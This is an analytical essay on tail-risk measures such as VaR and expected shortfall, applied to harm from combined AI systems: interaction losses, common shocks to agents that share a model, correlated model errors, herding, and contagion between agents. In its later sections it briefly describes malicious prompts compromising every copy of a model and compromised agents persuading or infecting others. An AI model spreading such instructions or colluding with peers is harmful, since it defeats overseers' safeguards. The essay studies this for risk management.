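Suppose two insurers each face an independent Pareto loss with α = 0.5, and they agree to split the total equally. Each now bears the average of the two losses. That average is very large almost only when one of the two losses is enormous, so each insurer has doubled its chances of being hit. Sharing halves the size of the hit, but with such a heavy tail this lowers the probability of exceeding a high threshold only by a factor of √2. Overall, the probability rises by a factor of 2/√2, or about 1.41. For a general tail index the factor is

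2 × 2^(−α) = 2^(1−α)

This is below 1 if α is above 1, which is the usual case for pooling. The agreement raised each insurer's chance of losing more than 10,000 from 1% to 1.41%.

For α = 0.5, the distribution of the sum has an exact formula, so the two sides of the subadditivity inequality are easy to compare.

| Level | VaR of each loss | Sum of the two VaRs | VaR of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
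| 10% | 1.23 | 2.47 | 3.55 |
| 50% | 4 | 8 | 14.9 |
| 90% | 100 | 200 | 399 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 20,000 | 39,999 |

For the loans in the first section, VaR violated subadditivity at the 95% level, but a bank could have avoided that by choosing 99%. Chen, Lin and Wang (2026) show in *Universal Value-at-Risk superadditivity* that no level avoids the problem for any number of independent Pareto losses with tail indices of 1 or less. The VaR of the total always exceeds the sum of the separate VaRs, even if the indices differ or the losses are weighted unequally.

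Apart from one special case, VaR can be superadditive at every level only if the average loss is infinite. If VaR were superadditive at every level for losses with finite averages, averaging it over the worst levels would make ES superadditive too. But ES is subadditive, so the ES of the combined loss would have to equal the sum of the individual ES values. Chen and colleagues show that this happens only if the losses are comonotonic, meaning that they always rise and fall together.

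With α = 0.5, the combined 99% VaR is 20,000 for two comonotonic losses and 39,999 for two independent ones. VaR ranked the two loans in the same order, but only because VaR does not reflect the size of the double default. Here the ranking is right, because the independent total is more likely to exceed any threshold above the minimum, so anyone who prefers smaller losses should prefer the comonotonic pair. The usual case for subadditivity fails because, when one loss can be thousands of times larger than the other, a tolerable outcome for one offsets almost nothing.

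Harm counted in whole lives is a partial exception. Müller (2026), in *Weighted universal Value-at-Risk Superadditivity for discrete distributions*, proves that for discrete losses, the inequality can't hold for every level and every weighting unless the losses are essentially comonotonic. The proof relies on very uneven weights, such as 99.9% of one loss and 0.1% of another. With equal weights the inequality can still hold, as it does for two St. Petersburg lotteries.

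Other kinds of dependence can make pooling better or worse. Embrechts, Lambrigger and Wüthrich (2009), in *Multivariate extremes and the aggregation of dependent risks*, describe elliptical distributions, for which VaR is subadditive at levels of 50% and above even when the averages are infinite. With these distributions, large gains on one position can offset large losses on another. If the positions can only lose, this advantage disappears at high levels. For n independent losses with the same α, the paper gives n^(1/α−1) as the limiting ratio of the VaR of the total to the sum of the individual VaRs, which is about 2.7 for ten losses with α = 0.7.

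An analyst who knows nothing about how the losses depend on each other has to allow for a higher ratio. *Diversification limit of quantiles under dependence uncertainty* (Bignozzi, Mao and colleagues, 2016) gives the worst ratio for two such losses at very high quantile levels as 2^(1/α). At α = 0.5 this is 4, twice the figure for independent losses. At α = 2, where the average is finite, it is still 1.41.

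### Putting a ceiling on harm

Actual losses have an upper limit, because an accident can't kill more people than are alive or destroy more wealth than exists. ES is therefore always finite, and subadditivity is a real constraint again.

Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, accept that the financial world is finite but defend infinite-mean models because such models often fit the data better. They warn that imposing a bound can give varying or even misleading results. The following table shows how this can happen when the minimum loss is one death and any loss above the cap is counted as equal to the cap.

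| Tail index α | VaR, 99% | ES, 99%, cap of 800 million | ES, 99%, cap of 8 billion | ES, 99%, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 5.6 million | 17.9 million | infinite |
| 0.6 | 2,154 | 907,000 | 2.28 million | infinite |
| 0.7 | 720 | 155,000 | 310,000 | infinite |
| 1 | 100 | 1,690 | 1,920 | infinite |
| 1.5 | 22 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

With α = 1.5, the cap makes no visible difference to the ES. With α = 0.5, raising the cap tenfold more than triples the ES, and half of the 17.9 million comes from a 1 in 89,000 chance of reaching the cap. The ES is finite in this case, but it depends mostly on the assumed cap.

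The cap has a factual basis, since the world's population is known quite accurately, but it is doubtful that the same power law continues all the way up to it. Some accidents may be unable to kill more than a few million people, for instance because they depend on one region's power grid, and a cap of 8 billion would greatly overstate their ES. A more useful cap is the most harm that a particular system could do, but this is much harder to find than the world's population.

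The way an analyst imposes the cap matters too. If losses above 8 billion are excluded from the distribution instead of counting as 8 billion, the ES at α = 0.5 falls from 17.9 million to 8.9 million. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose a smoother method. For a loss y between a minimum L and a maximum H, they define

z = L − H × log((H − y)/(H − L))

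When y is far below H, z is almost equal to y. As y approaches H, z goes to infinity. Because z has no upper limit, the analyst can fit a power law to it and reverse the transformation to get a finite average for y. If z has a tail index of 0.5, the 99% ES of y is about 15.8 million when H is 8 billion and 5.0 million when H is 800 million. The method removes the abrupt cut-off, but the answer depends on H almost as much as before.

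Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied this approach to deaths in major pandemics over about 2,500 years. The raw data look as though they came from a distribution with an infinite average. Cirillo and Taleb stress that the risk is large but finite, and that the data still contain useful information about it.

A cap restores the subadditivity of ES but little of the benefit from diversification. With a cap of 8 billion on each of two independent losses and α = 0.5, the separate ES figures add up to 35.76 million and the ES of the total is 35.74 million, a reduction of less than 0.1%. The 99% VaR of the total is still 39,999, twice the sum of the separate VaRs, because a cap that high doesn't affect the 99th percentile. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*, likewise extend their results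 on pooling to bounded Pareto losses. So the reply is correct about the axiom, but the combined risk of two independent systems with tails like these is still about the sum of their separate risks.

### The dismal theorem

Climate economists have had much the same dispute. In 2009, Martin Weitzman published what he called the dismal theorem, which concerns how much people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. An extra unit is worth more to the poor than to the rich, and in the standard utility function Weitzman used, its value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Severe climate change might bring consumption close to zero, so the amount people should give up depends on how likely that is.

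Scientists have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data. Even if the outcomes are normally distributed, uncertainty about their spread makes the forecast a Student's t-distribution, which has a power-law tail. Weitzman showed that the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is then infinite, so people should apparently be willing to give up almost everything for it.

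This problem affects more distributions than the one with ES, which arises only when α is 1 or less. Expected utility under Weitzman's utility function in effect depends on the average of an exponential function of the loss, and that average is infinite for any power law, even one with α = 20. The entropic risk measure, the convex measure mentioned in the first section, is infinite for the same reason.

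ES has a similar problem if an analyst takes the worst case over all the models that the data don't rule out. *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) considers a measure that does this, with a penalty for models that fit the data badly. Even if every Pareto model considered has a finite average, the measure is infinite for any number of observations unless the losses are truncated. This is because ES grows without limit as α falls towards 1, while the penalty from a finite sample stays bounded.

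William Nordhaus replied that Weitzman's theorem needs special assumptions, in particular that the value of extra consumption has no upper limit. A society with such preferences would spend almost everything to remove a tiny chance of extinction, for example from an asteroid, and no society behaves like that. Robert Pindyck argued that if this value has a limit, a thin-tailed distribution can justify as much spending on climate policy as a fat-tailed one.

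Weitzman accepted that a bound makes the answer finite, but pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on the bound, which people know very little about. The critics seem right that the infinity is a product of the model and that nobody should base a policy on it. But their objection doesn't establish what the bound is, and cost-benefit analysis can't produce a usable answer without it.

### Which tail index would AI harm have?

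Direct evidence about α would require a record of many large losses caused by AI, and no such record exists. The Hill estimator, the usual way to estimate α, uses only the largest few per cent of a sample, and its standard error is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of losses used. With ten large losses and an estimate of 0.85, the standard error is 0.27, so α could easily be on either side of 1. Telling 0.85 from 1 would take more than 100 large losses.

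The indirect evidence comes from the kinds of harm that AI might make more common. Chen and Wang collect published estimates for many types of loss:

| Type of loss | Estimated tail index |
|---|---|
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Banks' operational losses, by business line | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Earthquake losses | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| Deaths in pandemics | below 1 |

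Cyberattacks and engineered pandemics are two of the main ways people fear AI could cause a catastrophe. If AI only made such events more frequent, without changing the distribution of their sizes, the harm would have the same tail index as those events. When losses are added, the heaviest tail determines the tail of the total. If one component of a system's harm has α = 0.6, the total has a tail index of at most 0.6, however mild the other components are.

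Cirillo and Taleb expect heavy tails from infectious diseases but not from falls from ladders, because only the diseases spread by multiplication, and they warn against comparing the two kinds of death. By the same reasoning, malicious software that copies itself would probably have a much heavier tail than bad advice that a chatbot gives to one user at a time.

This evidence is suggestive at best, and even the estimates for familiar disasters are open to dispute. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) compared the 72 epidemics that Cirillo and Taleb used with an artificial sample from a log-normal distribution, which always has a finite average. The two samples looked much alike, so we can't tell from the record of epidemics whether the tail is a power law. AI might also change the tail, for example by letting one attacker reach thousands of targets at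 once, or by helping defenders contain an attack before it spreads.

Accepting the range for cyber losses would still leave a large uncertainty. If deaths followed the same power law with a cap of 8 billion, the 99% ES would fall from 2.28 million deaths at one end of that range to 310,000 at the other, a factor of about seven. Raising the cap from 800 million to 8 billion changes the ES by a factor of only two to three.

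## What does subadditivity require, and what does it leave open?

Expected shortfall (ES) is subadditive, so the risk it assigns to the sum of two losses is never greater than the sum of their separate risks. This seems to be a problem for AI, because two systems that are each fairly safe might do far more harm when they work together. *Compositional Risk Measures*, a web page on measuring risk in systems with several AI components, states that subadditivity "must reflect reality" and that coherent measures need modification if combining AI systems creates super-additive risks, meaning risks greater than the sum of the separate ones.

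This argument confuses adding two losses with running two systems together. Subadditivity limits the risk of X + Y, the sum of two given losses. The harm from running two systems together may not equal that sum, and subadditivity does not limit how large that harm can be.

### Portfolios and their values

Finance had a similar dispute about markets with few buyers. Some mathematicians came to prefer convex risk measures because a shareholder can't sell half a company at the market price.

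Acerbi and Scandolo (2008), in *Liquidity risk theory and coherent measures of risk*, defend coherent measures by asking what their axioms apply to. They distinguish a portfolio p, which is a list of holdings, from its value V(p), which is an amount of money. The axioms apply to amounts of money. If every share sells at a fixed price, two portfolios held together are worth the sum of their separate values, and a measure that is coherent for values is coherent for portfolios too. In an illiquid market, it may be that

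V(p + q) ≠ V(p) + V(q)

The risk of holding p and q together can then exceed their combined separate risks, even though the measure satisfies every axiom.

*Liquidity and coherent risk measures* (Scandolo and Acerbi, 2011) shows how this happens, using an order book for one Italian company's shares. Buyers were offering €0.925 for the first 3,300 shares, €0.92 for the next 1,000 and €0.90 for the 5,000 after that. An owner of 3,300 shares could sell them for €3,052.50, while an owner of 6,600 would get €6,042.50, which is €62.50 less than twice as much. The effect can be much larger. For a basket of 36 American shares, the cost of selling everything immediately rose from 0.2% of a $1 million portfolio to 11% of a $100 million one. Scandolo and Acerbi would include this cost in the portfolio's value and leave the risk measure unchanged. They call coherent measures "perfectly adequate" for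 liquidity risk.

### The interaction loss

The same reasoning works for AI if systems take the place of portfolios and harm takes the place of value. Let L(A) be the stand-alone loss of system A, meaning the harm it would cause if system B were absent, and let L(B) be the stand-alone loss of B. The interaction loss, I, is the harm that the two cause when they operate together, minus the sum of their stand-alone losses. By definition, then,

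L(A with B) = L(A) + L(B) + I

Applying subadditivity twice gives

ρ(L(A with B)) ≤ ρ(L(A)) + ρ(L(B)) + ρ(I)

An interaction loss can be an increase in a kind of harm that already occurs without the interaction. If A alone fails in 1% of cases, and the presence of B raises this to 3%, the interaction loss is the harm from the failures in the additional 2% of cases.

In a more extreme invented example, A and B each have a 1% chance of causing a loss of 100. Running them together adds a 0.1% chance of a loss of 10,000. All three events are independent.

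| Loss | ES, 99% | Value-at-risk (VaR), 99% |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 100 | 0 |
| B alone | 100 | 0 |
| L(A) + L(B), without the interaction | 101 | 100 |
| Interaction loss | 1,000 | 0 |
| A with B | 1,091 | 100 |

The worst 1% of cases for the pair fall into three groups. In 0.1% of cases the interaction occurs, and the average loss is 10,002. In about 0.01%, both systems fail separately and the loss is 200. The remaining 0.89% have a loss of 100. The ES is therefore 0.1 × 10,002 + 0.01 × 200 + 0.89 × 100, or about 1,091.

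Subadditivity holds throughout. The ES of L(A) + L(B) is 101, below the separate figures' sum of 200, and the ES of the pair is below the bound of 100 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,200. Yet the ES of the pair is more than five times 200. A regulator who tested and approved A and B separately, and took 200 as the upper limit on their combined risk, would greatly underestimate that risk without violating any axiom.

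A different risk measure would not have helped this regulator. The separate tests show only that each system loses 100 with a probability of 1%, and no formula can derive a loss of 10,000 from that information. Given the loss of the pair, ES clearly reflects the danger, while VaR is 100 with or without the interaction. Replacing ES with a measure that isn't subadditive is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting the problem.

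Common-cause failures do not by themselves make risk super-additive, although *Compositional Risk Measures* gives them as its example. If A and B always failed at the same moment but caused no more harm than they would separately, their losses would be comonotonic and their combined ES would be 200, exactly the sum of their individual values. Acerbi and Tasche write that the risk of the whole equals the sum of its parts only when the sources of risk "may conspire to act altogether", by which they mean that the losses happen at the same time. Two AI systems that conspired in the ordinary sense could do things that neither could do alone.

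If the ES of a pair exceeds the sum of the separate figures, there must be an interaction loss, but there can also be one when the ES of the pair is below that sum. Suppose the interaction loss in the example is 900 instead of 10,000. The ES of the pair is then about 181, which is below 200 and looks like successful diversification, even though the interaction has raised it from 101. A regulator who only checks whether the pair's ES exceeds the sum would miss an event nine times as bad as either system's own failure.

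Interaction losses can also be negative. Suppose B is a harmless monitor that blocks 90% of A's failures. The pair loses 100 with probability 0.1%, so its ES is 10. The bound is still 100, because the interaction loss is −100 in 0.9% of cases and zero in the rest, and its worst 1% of outcomes are all zero. The bound is correct, but it doesn't reflect the monitor's benefit, so it can't help a company decide whether to buy the monitor.

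The comparison with markets is limited because an order book shows roughly what a larger sale would fetch, but nothing comparable exists for the harm two AI systems would do together. The interaction loss is also calculated from three outcomes, at most one of which can occur in any deployment. Estimating it requires either joint tests or a model of how the systems affect each other, and there may be many combinations to consider, since ten systems form 1,013 groups of two or more.

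Illiquid markets also have a guarantee that AI systems lack. Acerbi and Scandolo prove that under their definition of value, portfolio risk is convex, so the risk of a half-and-half mixture of two portfolios is never greater than the average of their risks. Suppose two copies of AI system A always fail together and don't otherwise interact, and the same is true of two copies of B. Each pair has an ES of 200, but one copy of each, which is the half-and-half mixture of the two pairs, has an ES of 1,091. Mixing the systems creates the extra risk, so even convexity fails at the level of systems.

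### When deployment doubles

Nagaraj and Lee drop positive homogeneity from their risk measure for AI agents because, they argue, risk grows faster than deployment once human reviewers have no spare capacity and the agents' areas of reach overlap. This may well be true of many deployments, but it doesn't justify dropping the axiom. Positive homogeneity compares a loss X with the loss 2X, and doubling the number of agents may cause a loss quite different from 2X.

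Suppose each agent makes one transfer a day, and 1% of transfers are harmful and cost $1,000 each. Reviewers can check 100 transfers a day and block 90% of the harmful ones they check. With 100 agents, an average of one transfer a day is harmful, and the expected loss after review is $100 a day. With 200 agents, half of the transfers go unchecked. The expected loss is still $100 a day from the checked half, but it is $1,000 from the unchecked half, for a total of $1,100. Doubling the number of agents multiplies the expected loss by 11. Expected loss satisfies positive homogeneity exactly, and it still reflects this increase.

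The point about overlapping reach is less convincing, because overlap can slow the growth of harm. If two agents can each leak the same 1,000 customer records, together they can still leak only those 1,000. Overlap makes the harm worse only if it lets several agents do something that one couldn't, such as approving each other's payments.

Dropping the axiom also creates a problem for Nagaraj and Lee. They describe their measure as convex but not coherent, yet they list subadditivity among the axioms it still satisfies, and convexity alone does not guarantee subadditivity. They could avoid this problem by putting the faster growth into the loss, since the tail limits in their framework already use ES.

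Saturated reviewers change the loss itself, so they are a weaker reason to question positive homogeneity than Cass Sunstein's view that harm grows faster than the number of deaths, which is a judgement about how bad a known loss is.

### Does a merger create extra risk?

The best-known summary of subadditivity makes it easy to confuse adding losses with combining systems. Artzner and colleagues wrote that "a merger does not create extra risk". Read literally, this is a claim about combining firms, and it isn't always true. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) gives the 2008 merger of Bank of America and Merrill Lynch as a counterexample.

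The same paper responds to Tasche's objection that a measure without subadditivity can tempt a large firm to split up. It points out that a subadditive measure can tempt banks to merge until they are too big to fail. It is hard to say in general which temptation is worse, so incentives alone don't settle whether a measure should be subadditive.

Suppose two banks each have 10 in capital and one loses 25. If they are separate, that bank fails and its creditors lose 15, while the other bank keeps its 10. If they have merged, their joint capital absorbs 20 and the creditors lose only 5, but both businesses fail. The total loss is 25 either way, and the merger only changes who bears it.

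Dhaene and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If the merged firm keeps the full capital of both firms, the merger never increases the total uncovered loss or the shareholders' remaining capital. They assume that the merger doesn't change the underlying losses, but acknowledge that real mergers can do so by changing management, strategy and costs.

They also point out that a merger removes a legal firewall, which typically makes the whole system more likely to fail. In the example, the second business's failure might cut off credit to local firms that did nothing wrong. If the regulator cares about those firms, it should count their losses as an interaction loss. Adding up only the two banks' own losses omits the local firms' losses, whichever risk measure the regulator then applies.

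Dhaene and colleagues' main criticism is that a coherent measure can be "too subadditive". A merged firm has to hold less capital than its parts did separately, and the difference is missing if both parts do badly at once, even without any interaction.

Their example has two losses, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The losses are identical in the worst 10% of cases and unrelated in the rest. At the 85% level, each has an ES of 0.925, for a total of 1.85, but their sum has an ES of 1.8. A merger therefore frees 0.05 of capital. It also raises the average uncovered loss from about 0.0056 to 0.01, because the two losses offset each other only in the milder cases, while the lower capital leaves more of the loss uncovered in the severe ones.

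No subadditive rule can entirely prevent a merger from increasing the loss left uncovered. When both losses exceed their separate capital requirements, a merged firm with less than the combined capital leaves more uncovered than the two separate firms would. Dhaene and colleagues show that a regulator who wants to rule this out in every state of the world cannot allow any reduction in capital for losses that can both exceed their requirements at once.

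Their proposed condition is more lenient. It requires that a merger not increase the sum of the average uncovered loss and the cost of capital, which is the capital held multiplied by a rate ε. The merger in the example meets this condition if ε is at least 8.75%. Any subadditive capital requirement that never falls below VaR at level 1−ε satisfies the condition for all pairs of losses.

This criticism matters for AI wherever the measured risk determines the size of a shared reserve, such as the number of engineers on call to shut systems down. Two companies that pool their engineers might reasonably employ fewer in total, but they would then be short of staff if both companies' systems failed on the same day. If the uncovered losses are deaths, a regulator might set ε close to zero, and almost any pooling that raised the average number of deaths would then fail the condition.

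### A fact about the world or a rule for the measure?

Acerbi and Tasche think that subadditivity "belongs to everybody's concept of risk". Dhaene and colleagues reply that there is no best set of axioms, because accepting any set depends on believing its axioms. They also object to the word "coherent", since it suggests that every other measure is inadequate.

Whether a particular measure is subadditive is a question of mathematical proof. ES is subadditive, and no experiment with AI systems could show otherwise. Whether to use a subadditive measure depends on what the number is for. Experiments can, however, refute the claim that L(A with B) equals L(A) + L(B). If "subadditivity must reflect reality" means that people should not assume this equation without evidence, it is good advice, but about how to describe the loss rather than about the risk measure.

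The axiom is still open to criticism, even if its defenders can relabel some apparent counterexamples as interaction losses. A genuine objection needs two losses whose sum everyone agrees on, and a good reason to assign that sum more risk than the two separate risks combined. The previous section described losses that meet this standard, which are so heavy-tailed that pooling them makes a large loss more likely at every threshold. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* makes the general point that diversification isn't always beneficial.

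Whether a case counts as an objection to subadditivity sometimes depends on the unit of loss. Suppose two AI systems each run the computers of one hospital, and a failure of either system closes that hospital's 100 beds. The city can cope without 100 beds but not without 200. If the loss is the number of closed beds, the two losses add up, and someone who thinks that closing 200 beds is far more than twice as bad as closing 100 has a reason to reject subadditivity. If the loss is the number of deaths, the additional deaths when both hospitals close are an interaction loss, and the case is no objection to the axiom.

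Counting deaths seems better here, because we can then use evidence to correct the estimate. If the city opens an emergency ward that could replace the missing beds, the interaction loss falls and so does the measured risk. A measure that penalized large numbers of closed beds would assign the same risk as before. But counting deaths requires somebody to know that the two hospitals depend on each other, which testing each hospital's system separately would never reveal.

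## When do AI systems together cause more harm than the sum of their separate harms?

AI systems cause more harm together than the sum of their separate harms when they interact, meaning that one system's presence changes how often another fails or how much damage it does. Failing at the same time is not enough. A shared failure removes the benefit of diversification, which can greatly increase the combined risk, but expected shortfall (ES) is subadditive, so the ES of the summed losses can't exceed the sum of their separate ES values.

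### One shock that hits every agent

Agents that run on the same model share its weaknesses. A bad update, or a malicious prompt that works on every copy, could make all of them misbehave at once. Nagaraj and Lee express this as a theorem about a fleet of agents, in which each agent's harm is

M × B + ξ

B is 1 if the common shock occurs and 0 otherwise, M is the damage the shock does through each agent, and ξ is the agent's other harm, which is independent of everything else. In a large fleet, the other harm averages out to its mean μ. The shock does not average out. If it has a probability p of at most 1−τ, the ES of the average harm per agent approaches

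M × p/(1−τ) + μ

Suppose the shock has a probability of 0.5% and adds 100 to each agent's harm, which is otherwise always 1. At the 99% level, the shock occurs in half of the worst 1% of cases, so each agent's harm is 101 in that half and 1 in the other. The ES per agent is therefore 51, compared with an expected loss of 1.5. Because the other harm is fixed, the ES per agent is 51 for any number of agents. For 1,000 agents, the ES of the total is 51,000, which equals the sum of the separate figures, as it does for any comonotonic losses.

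If each of the 1,000 agents faced its own independent shock instead, the ES per agent would be about 2.2. Someone who wrongly assumed independence would underestimate the ES by a factor of more than 20, even though the agents do not interact.

Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of customer operations agents shows a milder effect. A single agent needs $2,245 of "99% capital" against recoverable financial losses. (They don't specify whether this is value-at-risk or ES.) The requirement falls to $153 per agent in a fleet of 256 independent agents, and to $782 per agent in a fleet of 256 that share a model. The shared-model requirement is about five times the independent one, but still only 35% of what a single agent needs. This contradicts the paper's statement that such a fleet earns "zero diversification credit". In the simulation, an attack on one agent makes attacks on the others more likely but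 not certain, so pooling still reduces the capital needed per agent.

A prompt that works on one copy of a model works on all of them, so attackers can gain more from targeting a widely used model for much the same effort. Nagaraj and Lee show that risk can rise with the size of the fleet as a result. If a larger fleet raised the probability of the shock from 0.5% to 0.8%, the ES per agent would rise from 51 to 81. The agents would then be more dangerous together than separately, even if they never exchanged messages, because the presence of the others makes an attack on each one more likely.

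An obvious remedy is to use several different models. How much this helps depends on both the ES level and the models. With two equally common models whose shocks are independent, a shock is almost twice as likely but affects only half the agents. Nearly all of the worst 1% of cases now involve a shock, with half the harm, and the ES is still 51. Ten independent models would lower it to about 12. But these figures assume that the models fail independently.

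### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 language models to multiple-choice questions and a job-applicant screening task. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a Stanford leaderboard of 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

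Models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern still holds for today's much stronger models, buying from several suppliers will provide less protection as the models improve.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found the same thing in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, which would have inflated these figures. The paper suggests that the models resemble each other because they learn from much of the same text, receive similar training from human feedback and share a basic architecture.

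Two models may agree often simply because some questions are hard, as *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out, so a high rate of agreement doesn't necessarily mean that their errors are related. Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 68% of the questions. But if half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model independently gets 60% of the others right, they agree on 76%. The amount of "excess" agreement therefore depends on whether the baseline accounts for question difficulty.

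This objection affects how we explain the losses more than how we add them up. In the example, the two models are wrong together on 8% of questions, twice the 4% expected if their errors were independent. A hospital that assumes independence and uses the second model to check the first will miss twice as many errors as it expects, whether the cause is shared training data or hard questions.

Drawing conclusions about catastrophes from test questions is more doubtful. Two models that give the same wrong answer in a test don't necessarily fail on the same day in use, and most wrong answers do little damage. These studies provide evidence of correlation, but not of harm that appears only when systems interact. They also don't measure how often a single event would make many deployed systems fail at once, so they can't supply the probability p in the common-shock formula.

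Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation shows how a correlation can still lead to an interaction loss. Twenty firms each choose a language model at random to rank the applicants, and interview the top quarter. About 20% of applicants get no interview anywhere. If the firms ranked people at random, the figure would be 0.75²⁰, about 0.3%. Part of this gap is legitimate, since good screening systems should agree that some applicants are unsuitable. For the other applicants, whether there is an interaction loss depends on what we count as the loss, as it did for the hospital beds. Mistaken rejections add up across firms, but the number of suitable people left without work may not, since one firm's mistake may do no harm unless the other nineteen make it too.

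### Many claims at once

Insurers use the term "accumulation of risk" for the possibility that one event will bring claims on many policies. The common-shock example shows why this worries them. When 1,000 customers each insure one agent, the insurer has to hold about 2.2 per policy if the agents fail independently, but 51 if they share a model. Selling another 1,000 policies would lower the first figure but not change the second.

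Insurers appear to be preparing to exclude AI from their policies, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market that is split on whether to cover AI. Many policies don't mention it, which could lead to disputed claims under cyber insurance, professional liability insurance and cover for third-party risks. The omission could also hide an accumulation of risk, since a single faulty model might cause claims under several types of policy that an insurer had modelled separately.

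Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its stock market listing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). This is a developer's warning to investors about the size of a loss, and it doesn't estimate how many of an insurer's customers would claim at once. The exclusions are also weak evidence of accumulation, since an insurer might refuse to cover AI merely because there are too few past claims to set a price.

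### When agents respond to each other

So far, one agent's behaviour has had no effect on another's. Nagaraj and Lee relax this assumption by letting each agent add to its own harm a share λ of the average harm done by its peers. An agent might, for example, sell shares because other agents are selling, or approve a dubious payment because others have approved similar ones. If A is the average harm per agent and H is the average harm without any response, then

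A = H + λA, so A = H/(1−λ)

With λ = 0.5, each unit of harm leads the other agents to add half a unit, which leads to another quarter, and so on, for a total of 2 units. In the common-shock example, each agent's harm becomes 202 if the shock occurs and 2 if it doesn't. The ES per agent therefore doubles from 51 to 102.

| 1,000 agents, each with an ES of 51 on its own | Expected loss per agent | ES per agent, 99% |
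|---|---|---|
| Independent shocks, no response | 1.5 | about 2.2 |
| Common shock, no response | 1.5 | 51 |
| Common shock, λ = 0.5 | 3 | 102 |

The second row is the worst case for shared failure alone. The third row exceeds the sum of the separate figures because an agent on its own has no peers to respond to, so its stand-alone ES is still 51. Interaction adds a loss of another 51 per agent, which brings the total exactly to the bound from the previous section.

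A constant λ does not create a tail in a large fleet that has none. Without a common shock, the harm per agent in the example is certain and rises from 1 to 2. The total harm is then twice the sum of the stand-alone losses, but the expected shortfall is no higher than the expected loss. Nagaraj and Lee reasonably conclude that anyone who describes communication between agents as a systemic risk has to explain what it amplifies.

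Their own explanation is that agents may defer to each other more under stress. Suppose every agent runs on a different model and its own harm is always 1, but λ rises from 0.1 in normal conditions to 0.6 in a crisis, which has a 0.5% probability. The harm per agent is then 1.11 in normal conditions and 2.5 in a crisis. The 99% ES is 1.81, compared with an expected loss of 1.12, even though the agents share only the environment in which they respond to each other, and no model or fault. Using more varied models would therefore not help. Dividing the agents into groups that face separate crises would reduce the excess of ES over expected loss, but slowly. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, 64 groups still leave about 9% of the excess, and a crisis that affects the whole market would still hit every group.

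Nagaraj and Lee describe a 2025 experiment in which language models replaced the financial professionals in a classic study of herding. The models followed their private information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the humans, which suggests a low λ. When instructed to maximize profits, however, the models began to follow the crowd in some situations where doing so was profitable. An operator may therefore be able to raise λ by changing a prompt. Nobody has yet tested whether models become more deferential in a crisis, and Nagaraj and Lee call the assumption that they do a conjecture.

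Scenarios can suggest where to look for such responses. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes an electricity grid run by AI agents, in which agents that trade power might imitate each other and destabilize prices, or learn to keep prices high without any explicit agreement. These scenarios are hypothetical, so they don't give a value for λ.

Agents' responses to each other can also reduce harm. If agents became more careful when their peers caused damage, λ would be negative, a case that Nagaraj and Lee leave out. With λ = −0.5, the same formula would give a lower ES per agent, 34 instead of 51.

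### When one failure causes another

Harm can also spread from one agent to the next, for example through a shared password or a file that contains malicious instructions. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of contagion, the decisive number is β, the average number of other agents to which one compromised agent passes the problem. If β is below 1, outbreaks die out after reaching a few agents. If β is above 1, an outbreak may grow until it has reached a share S of a large fleet, where

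S = 1 − e^(−βS)

With β = 1.5, S is about 58%. In this model, the chance that a problem starting with one random agent grows this far is also 58%. Otherwise, it dies out.

The effect on ES can be large. If each of 1,000 agents has a 1 in 100,000 chance of developing a fault that causes a loss of 1, the 99% ES of each agent on its own is 0.001, and the separate figures sum to 1. If the fault spreads with β = 1.5, the ES of the fleet is about 340. Staying below the threshold prevents large outbreaks but not all interaction losses. With β = 0.5, the average fault reaches two agents in total, which doubles the ES of the fleet from about 1 to about 2.

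Dividing the fleet into isolated segments limits how far a fault can spread. With ten equal segments and β = 1.5, an outbreak that starts in one place can reach at most about 5.8% of the fleet. Segmentation protects against accidents better than against attackers, who could start an outbreak in every segment.

The result also depends on which connections the engineers count. A compromised agent may be able to persuade another agent to do something harmful without breaking into it. Suppose each compromised agent infects an average of 0.8 others through technical links and persuades another 0.4. Neither route can sustain a large outbreak by itself, but together they give β = 1.2, enough to reach 31% of the fleet. This calculation assumes that a persuaded agent can spread the problem by both routes. If it can only persuade others, the two numbers don't add up to a single β, and this fleet stays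 below the threshold.

Contagion, mutual responses and a common shock can look the same in a record of total losses, because in each case many agents do harm at about the same time. Nagaraj and Lee note that such records can't separate the causes. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to change something deliberately, such as which agents can message each other, and see whether the losses change. Experiments with teams of AI agents allow this kind of comparison.

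### What a test of one agent misses

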